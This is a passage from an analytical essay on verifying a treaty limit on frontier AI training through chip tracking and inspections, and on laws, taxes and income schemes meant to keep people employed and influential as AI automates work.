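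Inspectors could then compare the totals. If factories had made a million chips and inspectors had certified the destruction of 10,000, there should be 990,000 left. If inspectors could account for only 980,000, then 10,000 would be missing. That is just 1% of production, but it would be enough to complete a forbidden training run in three days. Scher and colleagues therefore worry about the number of chips outside the system, not their share of the total.

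Chips sold before the treaty are harder to trace. Governments could require owners to report them, then check the reports against sales records, electricity use and interviews with technicians who build data centres. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips. Owners of large data centres could keep their chips where they are, but owners of smaller groups of chips might have to move them into a monitored building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

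Once inspectors have found the chips, they have to tell training from ordinary use. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange adjustments to one model, so they tend to draw power steadily and send one another a lot of data. Chips that answer users' questions work in smaller groups, and their load rises and falls with demand. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that software could classify a chip's work from signs such as power draw and memory use. Reinforcement learning is harder to tell from ordinary use because the model spends much of its training writing answers, as it does for users.

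The software would also have to be very accurate. Over 90 days, a data centre with 100,000 chips can perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A run of 10²⁴ operations, the treaty's limit, would use 0.3% of that. An operator who accounted for 99% of the chips' time could still have hidden three such runs in the other 1%.

American prosecutors allege that smugglers used replica servers to deceive inspectors, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). The intermediary in that case bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and about $510 million worth allegedly went to China within a few weeks. Random testing is a good defence against replicas. If 5% of the servers at a site are fake, an inspector who tests 60 has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% are fake, she has to test about 300 for the same chance. She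 must choose the servers herself and switch them on, because counting servers would not reveal replicas.

The draft AI treaty would allow inspections of undeclared sites on demand. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a similar right to short-notice inspections, which the inspected country can't refuse. Scher notes that no country has ever used that right. The AI treaty's inspection right is weaker because of the American and Chinese vetoes.

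### The limit of 16 chips

The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s, or other chips with the same total power, outside monitored sites. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵. They need

10²⁴ / (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds

to reach the level at which training is forbidden, or about five years. They reach 10²² operations, above which a developer needs approval, in only 18 days. Scher and colleagues' own figures are two years and about a week. They assume that the developer uses less precise numbers, which an H100 handles twice as fast, and keeps the chips busier.

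The next table shows the same calculation for larger groups, using the slower speed. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' view of how easily governments could find each group.

| H100s | Cost in 2025 | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations | How easy to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $500,000 | 18 days | 5 years | Difficult |
| 100 | $3.1 million | 3 days | 9.5 months | Probably difficult |
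| 1,000 | $31 million | 7 hours | 29 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 42 minutes | 3 days | Probably easy |
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 4 minutes | 7 hours | Easy |

Enforcement is weakest for groups of 100 to 1,000 chips, in the middle of the table, because they are small enough to hide and can finish a forbidden run within a year. A limit of 16 chips makes such groups illegal, but someone still has to find them. A lower limit would be even harder to enforce and would affect more hobbyists.

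Someone could also spread a training run across many small groups of chips. Sixty groups of 16 chips would take about a month to reach 10²⁴ operations if they worked together as efficiently as chips in one building, but slow connections between sites leave them idle much of the time. The draft counts chips as one group if they work together, wherever they are, but inspectors would first have to find out about groups too small to need registration.

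As algorithms improve, a fixed limit on chips gives less protection everywhere. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year, about two after two years, and less than one after three years to give the same protection.

### Checks built into chips

Chips could do some of this work themselves. Since May 2026, Nvidia has offered a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. A data-centre operator installs a program that reports each chip's activity, power use and faults. According to Nvidia, the program also runs a cryptographic check on the two newest chip families, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The chip signs a description of its configuration with a key from the manufacturer, and Nvidia's servers confirm that the chip is genuine and hasn't been tampered with, so a replica would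 fail. The service doesn't offer this check for the older Hopper family, which includes the H100.

An Nvidia service can estimate a chip's location from the time a signal takes to travel between the chip and Nvidia's servers, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. An operator can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner, so only a fast reply is good evidence of where the chip is. This is usually enough to identify the country, but it is much less reliable near a border, because the round-trip times for two sites 50 kilometres apart differ by at most half a millisecond.

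This software is better at helping honest operators prove that they comply than at catching smugglers, who can choose not to install it. When Nvidia announced the software, it said its chips had no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. A missing report is suspicious only if the operator had to send one. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require reports from "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The service covers more than 100,000 chips, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. That is about the same as the lowest estimate of how many H100s smugglers have taken into China. Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery but has not said what happens to customers who fail them, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

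A chip could also be designed to stop working after a set time or number of operations unless a regulator renewed its licence, so a stolen chip would eventually become useless. The licence has to be short to prevent a forbidden run. A thousand stolen chips with 90 days left could still perform 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the treaty's limit, but with 14 days left they could not reach it. But whoever issues short licences could shut down another country's hospitals and banks by refusing to renew them.

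| Mechanism | What it can establish | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location software | Roughly which country a chip is in | In use, where operators install it |
| Cryptographic identity check | That a chip is genuine and unaltered | In use on Nvidia's newest chips |
| Usage records | How busy a chip is and how much power it draws | In use for maintenance |
| Tamper-resistant proof of what a chip computes | Whether it is training a model | Research |
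| Expiring licences | That a regulator still permits the chip's use | Proposed |
| Chips that run only approved models | That nobody is using a forbidden model | Research |

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop on-chip checks that could withstand a capable government trying to cheat in secret. Getting them into enough chips would take longer. Less secure versions might take only months to develop and could still be useful against ordinary smugglers. The closest precedent they find for chips that run only approved models is copy protection on films and software, which has a poor record.

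A treaty would add a problem of trust, because Nvidia's servers determine whether a chip passes. China is unlikely to let an American company judge its compliance, and the United States would be just as reluctant to rely on a Chinese company. The two governments would need a system that both could examine.

### American law on chip location

Congress is close to requiring some of these checks on exported chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Eastland notes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet done so this year.

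The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information that someone had diverted their products, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The version that passed the committee gave the department a year to impose the tracking requirement. It did not require location technology or remote shutdown, and it let the department waive rules that would hurt American competitiveness.

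"Periodic" on-site audits would satisfy that version. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that a company expecting an inspection can move the evidence first, so inspections should be random or at very short notice. The alleged use of replica servers supports this objection.

In March, the chip industry's main trade group called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster said in an interview that Nvidia, a member of the group, had privately told him it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing from the company, but Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad makes his account more believable. He plans a stricter bill next year that would require advanced chips to have a valid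 licence before they could connect.

A separate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines resulting from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The sponsor's office says that at least eight Chinese smuggling networks have made deals worth more than $100 million each, so the fines could be large.

A chip can also stay in an approved country while a forbidden customer uses it over the internet. A Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November restricts such remote access by Chinese companies. To enforce it, officials need to know who rents the chips, but TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that location data can't show this.

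All these measures are designed to keep American chips away from China. None requires a company in the United States to report the size of the models it trains domestically. A treaty could use their tools, but China may see them as part of a campaign against it.

### Checking limits on research

Research is much harder to check than large training runs. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. About half of those methods took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Eight is half the number that the treaty would let anyone keep unmonitored, and Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small.

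But a method that works in a small experiment often fails in a large model, so a secret laboratory would want to test its ideas on more chips. The largest groups of chips would be monitored. If inspectors reviewed the training code run on them and found an unfamiliar method, they could ask where it came from. Scher considers this one of the most valuable checks, but it would not catch a laboratory with its own hidden data centre, which he calls the hardest problem.

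He lists 28 possible measures. Inspectors could interview researchers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already lets them interview staff at chemical sites. Auditors could work full time inside AI companies, as American nuclear inspectors have done at every power plant since 1978. Companies could be required to register research plans in advance and submit results before publication. Monitoring software could record what researchers do on their work computers, and the most sensitive work could take place in secure rooms without personal phones.

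Scher gives no error rates for these methods, and he notes that scientists have not established polygraphs as reliable for screening. Even a fairly accurate test would produce mostly false alarms, because so few researchers would be cheating. If 20 out of 10,000 researchers were cheating, a test that caught 80% of cheats but also flagged 10% of honest people would flag 16 cheats and 998 honest researchers. A positive result could justify a closer look at someone but would be a terrible basis for punishing her.

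Whistleblowers are more promising. The SEC, the American financial regulator, has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010, and Scher suggests that an AI treaty could also offer asylum to a whistleblower's family. If each person on a secret project had a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of exposure that year would be 87% for a project of 100 people and 18% for a project of ten. A brutal government could make both figures much lower by threatening workers' relatives.

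Whistleblowing would become less effective as AI took over AI research, because a secret project would need only a few people, and so few could expose it or refuse to take part. Automated police would remove a check on a dictator in the same way. Scher also expects that projects could then do without human experts and would need only computing power. Governments might find AI systems that do research easier to monitor than human researchers, because reading everything an AI system writes raises fewer legal objections.

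Imperfect checks on research can still be useful. Scher guesses informally that a legal ban would cut effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level, mostly because companies and investors would obey the law. If progress were proportional to effort, which is a crude assumption, a threefold gain in efficiency would take at least ten years instead of one. The limit of 16 chips would then stay effective for much longer. A secret project with capable AI researchers could undo much of that benefit.

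### Secrecy and privacy

Counting chips intrudes on few people, because hardly anyone but companies and laboratories owns more than 16 H100s. Inspecting what the chips do is much more intrusive, because a developer would have to show inspectors all its training code and data before a run of more than 10²² operations. The draft would require inspectors' access to be logged and forbid them to take data away, but they would still remember the methods they had read. Automated code review could reduce this risk by reporting only suspected violations. Each country would then have to trust that the reviewing software was reliable and that the other side had run it on the right code.

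The main burden on ordinary people would be monitoring of how they use AI. If existing models could do forbidden research, inspectors would need to know that nobody was using them for it. Scher describes software that would scan users' requests and the models' answers for signs of such research. AI companies already do similar scanning to detect misuse, but a government or an international body would have to verify that the new scanning covered virtually everyone. A government could make the software look for political criticism too. Scher warns that officials could use such systems for repression and that inspectors could suppress legitimate research.

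This is a strong reason to agree on limits before models can do AI research on their own, while inspectors can still focus on large training runs and don't need to monitor people's conversations.

### Measuring replacement

These checks cover how developers build AI and what their chips compute, not how many people AI has replaced. Officials could at least use a chip register to roughly estimate the most work AI could do. If the AI running on one chip could do the work of five people (an illustrative figure), a country with a million chips could automate the work of at most five million. But this maximum would rise as models became more efficient, and officials would still need employers' records to find out how many jobs had disappeared.

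Political influence is even harder to verify. An inspector checking compliance with the Shenzhen understanding on military AI could count every chip in an army's data centres and still not know whether the officer who approves the army's strikes has ever rejected one.

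## Can the law reserve jobs and decisions for people?

Many of the measures proposed against obsolescence depend on rules that restrict what people use AI for, however capable it becomes. A government can pass such a rule without a treaty or a way to measure intelligence. But a rule that requires human approval may provide little protection, because an officer who has never rejected a military strike still complies with it.

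The law can require that a person make or supervise certain decisions, reserve certain roles for people, stop AI systems from owning property, or tax employers who automate. Governments have already tried a mild version of each.

| Kind of limit | Example | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | EU AI Act, Article 14 | Passed, applies to most high-risk uses from December 2027 |
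| Human decision | California SB 947, on firing and discipline | Signed, applies from July 2027 |
| Reserved role | California AB 1979, on medical judgment | Signed in 2026 |
| No legal personhood | Laws in Idaho and Utah | Passed in 2022 and 2024 |
| Tax on automation | South Korea's cut in tax relief | Announced in 2017 |

### Required human decisions

The EU's oversight duty covers high-risk systems, including AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that the people supervising them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Supervisors must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendation. The National Law Review reports that an amendment postponed the duty for these uses from August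 2026 to 2 December 2027.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this second check for policing and border control, where a false match could lead to someone being detained.

Article 14 lets people intervene but doesn't limit how many cases each person handles. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the duty to help supervisors stay aware of automation bias is hard to enforce, and that the law, by focusing on developers, neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias. A supervisor may know about automation bias and still approve nearly everything because her employer gives her a minute per case.

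California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act" (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947*, 2026), is narrower and more specific. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they rely primarily on one, a person must check its output against other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews, and the employer can't use any output that this person can't corroborate. In court, once someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it complied with the law or didn't rely primarily on the system. The law doesn't define "primarily relies", and National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* predicts that this will lead to litigation.

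The fine is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes two hours of a manager's time at $60 an hour, it costs $120. An employer with a 10% chance of being caught would expect to pay only $50 for skipping the review, so the fine alone is too small to deter this. Public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages, which are probably the main deterrent.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025, calling it overly broad, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). That version would also have covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors, as National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains. Even the broader bill would have done little about obsolescence. It would have protected workers from unfair judgments by algorithms, but still allowed a human manager to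 replace a whole department with software.

A companion law, SB 951, deals directly with the replacement of workers but only requires disclosure. From January 2027, if automation wholly or substantially causes a mass layoff in California, the employer's layoff notice must list the occupations affected, the job functions it is automating and the technology involved. The state will publish summaries. Employers may be tempted to blame layoffs on something else, but the notices would give officials some of the data on replacement that they now lack.

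### What people do with a machine's advice

These laws assume that a human reviewer will notice when the machine is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a correct suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
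|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A second reviewer would miss many of the first one's errors. If two very experienced radiologists made mistakes independently, they would both misread the same 30% of the mammograms that had a wrong suggestion. For two inexperienced radiologists, the figure would be 64%. In practice the errors would overlap more, because both reviewers would see the same suggestion. These numbers come from a simulated product that was wrong unusually often. They show how strongly advice can mislead experts, but they don't measure how often this happens in hospitals.

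Letting people adjust a recommendation can even make decisions worse. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave 292 people an online prediction task and a choice between advice from an algorithm and advice from an equally accurate person. Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and its popularity rose by seven percentage points when they could adjust its answer. But they were less likely to intervene when the recommendation was among the least accurate, so the option to adjust it made their decisions less accurate. A legal right to override an algorithm could similarly reassure the public without protecting anyone.

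Health workers show a similar pattern. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study in which correct AI advice greatly improved 223 health workers' diagnoses, while wrong advice made them less accurate than no advice. The review also reports that people defer to AI more when its answers are harder to check, and that the AI's explanations do not reliably help. This is discouraging because the work employers will hand over to AI last is probably also the hardest to check.

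Judges look much more independent. In one study covered by *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and several other studies found frequent overrides. Judges in Kentucky at first adjusted to a risk tool but later drifted back towards their old habits, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). But overriding a tool does not always improve decisions. Some judges did better than the algorithm, but in another study a defendant's race helped predict when judges departed from its advice, and Black defendants received longer sentences.

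Doctors can also keep their own judgment. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in real clinics. Researchers tried to tell from physicians' notes which physicians had received help from the chatbot, and did hardly better than chance. The physicians had evidently not copied its text, though the result doesn't show whether they weighed its advice or ignored it.

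The judges and these physicians seem to stand apart because they had other information about the case and enough standing to disagree. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends much the same conditions. Supervisors should know that they may override the system, practise on cases with known errors, see how confident the system is, and suffer no career penalty for slowing things down. There is little evidence for any such set of conditions, because most studies of oversight use artificial tasks or are purely conceptual, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out.

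It also matters whether people see the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, a study by Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), people judged defendants in simulated trials and saw a supposed AI system's opinion either before or after reaching their own. Wrong opinions led to more mistaken judgments when they came first. A law could therefore require the human to decide before seeing the machine's answer. But she would then have to do the whole job herself, and the employer would save nothing on her time. Employers therefore have the most reason to avoid the most reliable form of oversight, which also does the most to keep people necessary.

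All of these studies measure accuracy, but the argument about obsolescence is mostly about power. A police officer who would miss a software error might still refuse an order to arrest a journalist. The experiments don't test for such refusals, so they are weaker evidence against human oversight as a check on rulers than as a check on mistakes. Still, an officer can only refuse if she understands what she would be approving.

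### Roles open only to people

Stricter laws reserve the work itself for people. California's AB 1979 bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) reports that another new law forbids lawyers to hand over core work entirely to AI. Both laws let AI help, so they preserve the professions but not the number of people in them.

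To protect the number of jobs, a law would have to limit how many cases each professional handles. A limit of 20 patients a day would keep five doctors employed for every 100 daily patients, however good the software became. It would also give each doctor time to disagree with the AI. But patients would pay for five doctors when one doctor using AI might be enough.

Reserving medical decisions for doctors could also make care worse. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could explain. The model on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Written cases leave out examining a patient and winning her trust, and the doctors might have done better with training in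 using the model. But if AI keeps its advantage in real clinics, reserving decisions for doctors will lead to avoidable deaths, and voters may not accept that to protect doctors' jobs.

The case for reserving roles is stronger where people value having a human decide. A defendant may want to be judged by someone who could in principle be in her place, even if software makes fewer mistakes. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) gives a different reason for reserving major government decisions. It argues that people lose the ability to deliberate if they stop doing it, so it may be worth accepting a slower and worse decision to keep them able to make the next one. This is plausible, since an official who has only ever approved budgets written by an AI system could hardly write one herself.

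### Property and legal personhood

Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law, such as owning property, signing contracts and suing. Companies have it even though they are not human. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny it to AI, along with animals and features of the natural environment. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by barring AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors.

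Kulveit and colleagues mention that some AI systems might effectively own themselves. Such a system could run a business, pay for its own chips and reinvest the profit, so that none of its income reached a person. Suppose AI systems owned 1% of all wealth and reinvested a return of 10% a year, while human owners earned the same return but spent half of it. AI systems would own half of all wealth after about a century. This is a reason to ban such ownership early, though a ban is less urgent than protecting wages.

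Banning AI systems from owning property is the least disruptive of these limits, because they own nothing today and nobody has to give anything up. But a ban would prevent an AI agent from having its own money or insurance to pay its victims. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a status of "electronic person" for advanced robots, partly so that they could be responsible for the damage they caused. Lawmakers can get the same benefit by making the owner or developer buy the insurance.

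The larger problem is that AI can control property without owning it. A human shareholder can let an AI system make every decision in a company and collect the dividends. She has the legal power to stop it, but if she no longer understands the business, she is in much the same position as the radiologist given a wrong suggestion. A ban on AI ownership keeps the income with people, though it may be very few people, and leaves control to be dealt with by the oversight rules.

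### Taxing automation

A tax lets employers automate but makes it more expensive. South Korea is the usual example. In 2017 its government announced that it would cut tax relief for companies investing in automation by up to two percentage points. Newspapers called this the world's first robot tax, although it only reduced an existing tax break. A company that bought $10 million of equipment would lose at most $200,000 in relief.

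Economists have traditionally opposed taxing machines. A classic result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees implies that a government should let firms produce as efficiently as possible and use other taxes to share the proceeds. Models that favour a robot tax assume that those other taxes can't share the proceeds well enough.

US taxes favour machines over workers, according to Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo. They estimate the effective tax rate at roughly 25% to 33% on labour and about 5% on equipment and software after the 2017 tax reform. If a worker costs an employer 100, including 25 in tax, and a machine costs 80 plus 5% tax, or 84, the employer buys the machine, even though without taxes the worker would be cheaper, at 75 rather than 80. The three economists would correct this bias by changing the general taxes on labour and capital, and would tax automation if that proved impossible.

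*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) models an economy in which robots compete with routine workers and raise everyone else's pay. The government can see people's incomes but can't tax them by occupation. A robot tax keeps routine wages higher, which narrows the pay gap that the income tax has to reduce. The tax is worthwhile while today's routine workers, who can no longer change occupation, are still working. Once they retire, the best rate is zero because younger people can choose other work. That result depends on other work being available, which it would not be if people became obsolete.

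*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2023) estimates that the best tax on robots is between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value, based on evidence of how robots have affected American wages. It also shows that the best rate may fall as automation spreads, even while inequality grows.

A tax meant to keep people employed would have to rise as machines get cheaper. Suppose a worker costs 100 and a machine that does the same job costs 60, then 30, then 15 as the technology improves. The last column assumes that inspectors catch one evader in ten, who then has to pay both the tax and the fine.

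| Cost of the machine | Tax that keeps the worker competitive | Tax as a share of the machine's cost | Fine needed to deter evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 67% | 360 |
| 30 | 70 | 233% | 630 |
| 15 | 85 | 567% | 765 |

A firm that evades the tax undetected saves the full amount, so the reward for evasion rises from 40 to 70 to 85. The amount society wastes by paying a worker to do what a cheaper machine could do rises equally.

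If a machine's cost halves every *h* years, a tax at a constant rate *τ* delays the worker's replacement by

*h* × log₂(1 + *τ*)

years. With *h* at two years, a 3.7% tax delays it by about five weeks, and South Korea's two percentage points by about three. Even a 100% tax buys only two years. The taxes that these economists recommend are thus far too small to keep people in work, and they were never meant to. They make a transition fairer and a little slower, like the taxes that Beraja and Zorzi and Lehr and Restrepo favour.

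Cutting the taxes on work is a better first step, because it removes a reason to automate without giving employers anything new to evade. If 25 of the 100 that a worker costs is tax, abolishing it reduces the tax needed on the first machine from 40 to 15. But the third machine would still need a tax of 60, and the government would lose the revenue it now collects from wages.

Any automation tax also needs a definition of automation. A welding robot is easy to recognise as automation, but a spreadsheet also replaces clerks, and the same language model may help one accountant and replace another. If the law taxes only equipment that replaces people, firms will say that their equipment assists people. Companies can also automate abroad and import the product, or buy the service from a foreign firm.

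A tax on AI companies' revenue avoids some of these disputes because those companies already record their sales. But it charges a hospital that uses AI to see more patients as much as one that uses it to dismiss nurses, and it misses employers who run a free model on their own computers. It is therefore better suited to raising money than to protecting particular jobs.

### Are these limits only stopgaps?

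Kulveit and colleagues expect these limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the reward for evading them rises and countries without such limits compete with those that have them. Similarly, in Sahoo's simulation, procedures for contesting AI decisions and for protecting attention to important issues postpone an irreversible loss of human capacity from 15–20 years to 25–35 but don't prevent it. The dates mean little, because Sahoo devised the equations himself.

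The reward for evasion has a limit only while the machine does the same job as the worker. In the example, it can never exceed 100, the cost of the worker, even if the machine becomes free. A fine of 900 would then always be enough at the same rate of detection, and governments already impose fines several times larger than the gain from an offence. But if AI can do something that no person could, such as designing a drug worth billions, the reward has no such limit.

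Some legal limits leave little to gain from evasion. If the law required a human judge, a court that secretly let software decide a case would have only an invalid judgment, provided the losing side could prove that no human had decided it. By contrast, a firm that secretly uses an untaxed machine still has a product to sell. Legislatures can use the same method for arrest warrants, company directors and military commissions, because these exist only through law. It would not work for bookkeeping, because correct accounts are just as valuable whoever prepared them. A judge could also sign whatever the software drafted, so the rule would still need the time limits and independent information that make oversight work.

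These roles also face less foreign competition. A factory that keeps its workers loses sales to foreign factories that automate, but a country can't use cheaper foreign courts in place of its own. Armies are an exception, since an enemy may have automated its own.

Reserving these roles would be affordable. If workers cost 100 each and AI costs 15, a country that kept people in every job would give up savings equal to 85% of its wage bill. If it kept them in only 5% of jobs, in courts, police forces and ministries, it would give up a little over 4%. That 5% would include many of the people who can stop a ruler by refusing to cooperate, so using the law to protect political leverage would cost less than using it to protect employment. Most of the other 95% would need another source of income.

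Relying on so few people is risky because a government can afford to pay a small group very well and recruit it for loyalty. Kulveit and colleagues note that security forces restrain rulers partly because they come from the population they police. Reserved roles would best preserve that restraint if many people from all parts of society held them for limited terms. Jury service already works roughly this way. A country could also choose some inspectors and reviewers by lot, although they would need training, and many would be less expert in the work than the AI they supervised.

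## How could people keep income and political power if their work is not needed?

If the law reserved only a small share of jobs for people, everyone else would need another source of income and a way to influence the government other than withholding their work. Income is the easier problem because governments already pay pensions and unemployment benefits.

### Income support in stages

Anthropic (2026) published an economic framework alongside Amodei's June essay. Its proposals for the United States expand as unemployment rises.

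| Unemployment | Main proposal | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts, eventually for all working-age adults | Wage insurance, tax credits for keeping workers, training grants |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance | Monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support | Options include basic income, public wealth funds and new taxes |

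Wage insurance helps people who have to take a lower-paid job. If a translator who earned $60,000 can find only a $40,000 job, a scheme that covers half the difference would pay her $10,000 a year for a limited time. Anthropic cites American evidence that such schemes pay for themselves, because people return to work sooner, claim less in benefits and pay more tax. Results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Wage insurance can't help someone who finds no job.

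The tax credits would reward companies that move staff into substantially different roles when they adopt AI. Much of the money would go to companies that would have kept their staff anyway. Suppose a firm with 100 workers would keep 90 without the credit, and a credit of $10,000 per retained worker persuades it to keep 95. The government then pays $950,000 to save five jobs, or $190,000 per job. Anthropic acknowledges the risks of fraud and of propping up unproductive firms. It also warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could do harm if the shock proves permanent, because they tie income more closely to employment.

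The unemployment rate is a risky trigger for this support because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. In a labour force of 100 with five people unemployed, if ten more lose their jobs and eight of them stop looking, the official rate rises only from 5% to 7.6%. Anthropic recommends also watching wages and labour force participation, but a law that releases money automatically would need exact thresholds for them.

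If unemployment reached 10%, Anthropic would also support regulations that slow the displacement of workers, as long as they applied to every firm. Anthropic's framework refers to how quickly firms put AI to use, although Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* summarises this position as support for slower AI development.

Anthropic's plan is vaguest about unemployment above historical peaks, the situation closest to people becoming obsolete. The company says it isn't ready to advocate specific policies for that situation, though it has promised $200 million for research on economic policy.

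### What a basic income would cost

A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount whether or not they work. Paying $12,000 a year to about 260 million American adults would cost $3.1 trillion, or roughly a tenth of GDP. The leading AI companies earn far less than that. If their combined revenue were $200 billion a year (a round figure for illustration), a government that took all of it could pay each adult only about $770 a year. A 20% tax on their revenue would cover the cost only if they took in $15.6 trillion a year, about half of current American GDP.

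The money would therefore have to come from the whole economy, including businesses that profit from using AI. Amodei suggests taxing relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax. Anthropic's framework also includes taxes on consumption and AI use. The net cost would be lower than $3.1 trillion, because people who still had well-paid jobs would return some of the money in tax and the payment could replace some existing benefits.

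Economic growth would make a basic income easier to afford. If AI doubled GDP, payments that had taken about a tenth of GDP would take about a twentieth. But tax revenue might not keep up, because the United States taxes labour more heavily than capital. Suppose it taxes labour income at 25% and capital income at 10%, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 30%. Revenue then falls from 19% of GDP to 14.5%, so the economy has to grow by 31% for the government to collect as much as before. A government that expects AI to replace workers should change its taxes before it needs the money.

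Even then, $1,000 a month would leave our translator with a fifth of her old salary. Paying every adult that salary would cost about half of current GDP.

### Owning part of the AI economy

People could instead own some of the capital that replaces them. The federal government has begun opening investment accounts for children at birth, and Anthropic wants to extend them to young adults and workers in exposed occupations, then to everyone of working age. The accounts can currently hold only index funds, but Anthropic would also let them hold shares in AI companies, according to the summary published with Amodei's June essay.

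Such accounts grow slowly. An account that earns 4% a year needs $300,000 to pay out $12,000 a year without shrinking. If the government put $10,000 into each account, reaching that amount would take about 70 years at 5% annual growth after inflation, or about 24 years at 15%. Anthropic concedes that the accounts can't compensate for permanent job losses that happen soon, which is why it wants to start them before disruption is visible. Its plan to let people withdraw money for retraining would help them change jobs but leave less in the accounts to grow.

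A public wealth fund would hold the investments collectively and pay everyone a dividend. If AI companies were worth $5 trillion and a fund owned 10% of them, each American adult's share would be about $1,900. At a 4% yield, that share would pay only $77 a year. If the companies became 20 times as valuable, the dividend would rise to about $1,500 without any new tax. Public ownership would therefore work like insurance, since it pays most if AI takes over most of the economy.

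Who controls the shares matters as well as who gets the dividends. A government that votes the shares of a large fund gains influence over AI companies, which could concentrate power further. Individual accounts avoid this if their owners can vote the shares. Such accounts are also harder to take away, because a government can cut a dividend in its annual budget but would have to confiscate private property to empty people's accounts.

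AI companies could also agree in advance to share exceptional profits. A company might promise to give away half of any profit above $500 billion a year, which would cost it nothing unless it became more profitable than any company in history. But it could go back on its promise as those profits became more likely. Drago and Laine note in *Defining the Intelligence Curse* that OpenAI's original structure would have distributed profits above certain limits to the world, and that the company then moved to remove those limits. A contract that outsiders could enforce in court would be safer. Fortune (2026) reported in June that President Trump was talking about "giving back something to the public", which is far less definite than such a contract.

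### Depending on a state that does not need you

The central objection to all these payments is that people who live on them depend on a state that no longer needs them. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse", in which some countries rich in oil or minerals have poor populations and bad governments.

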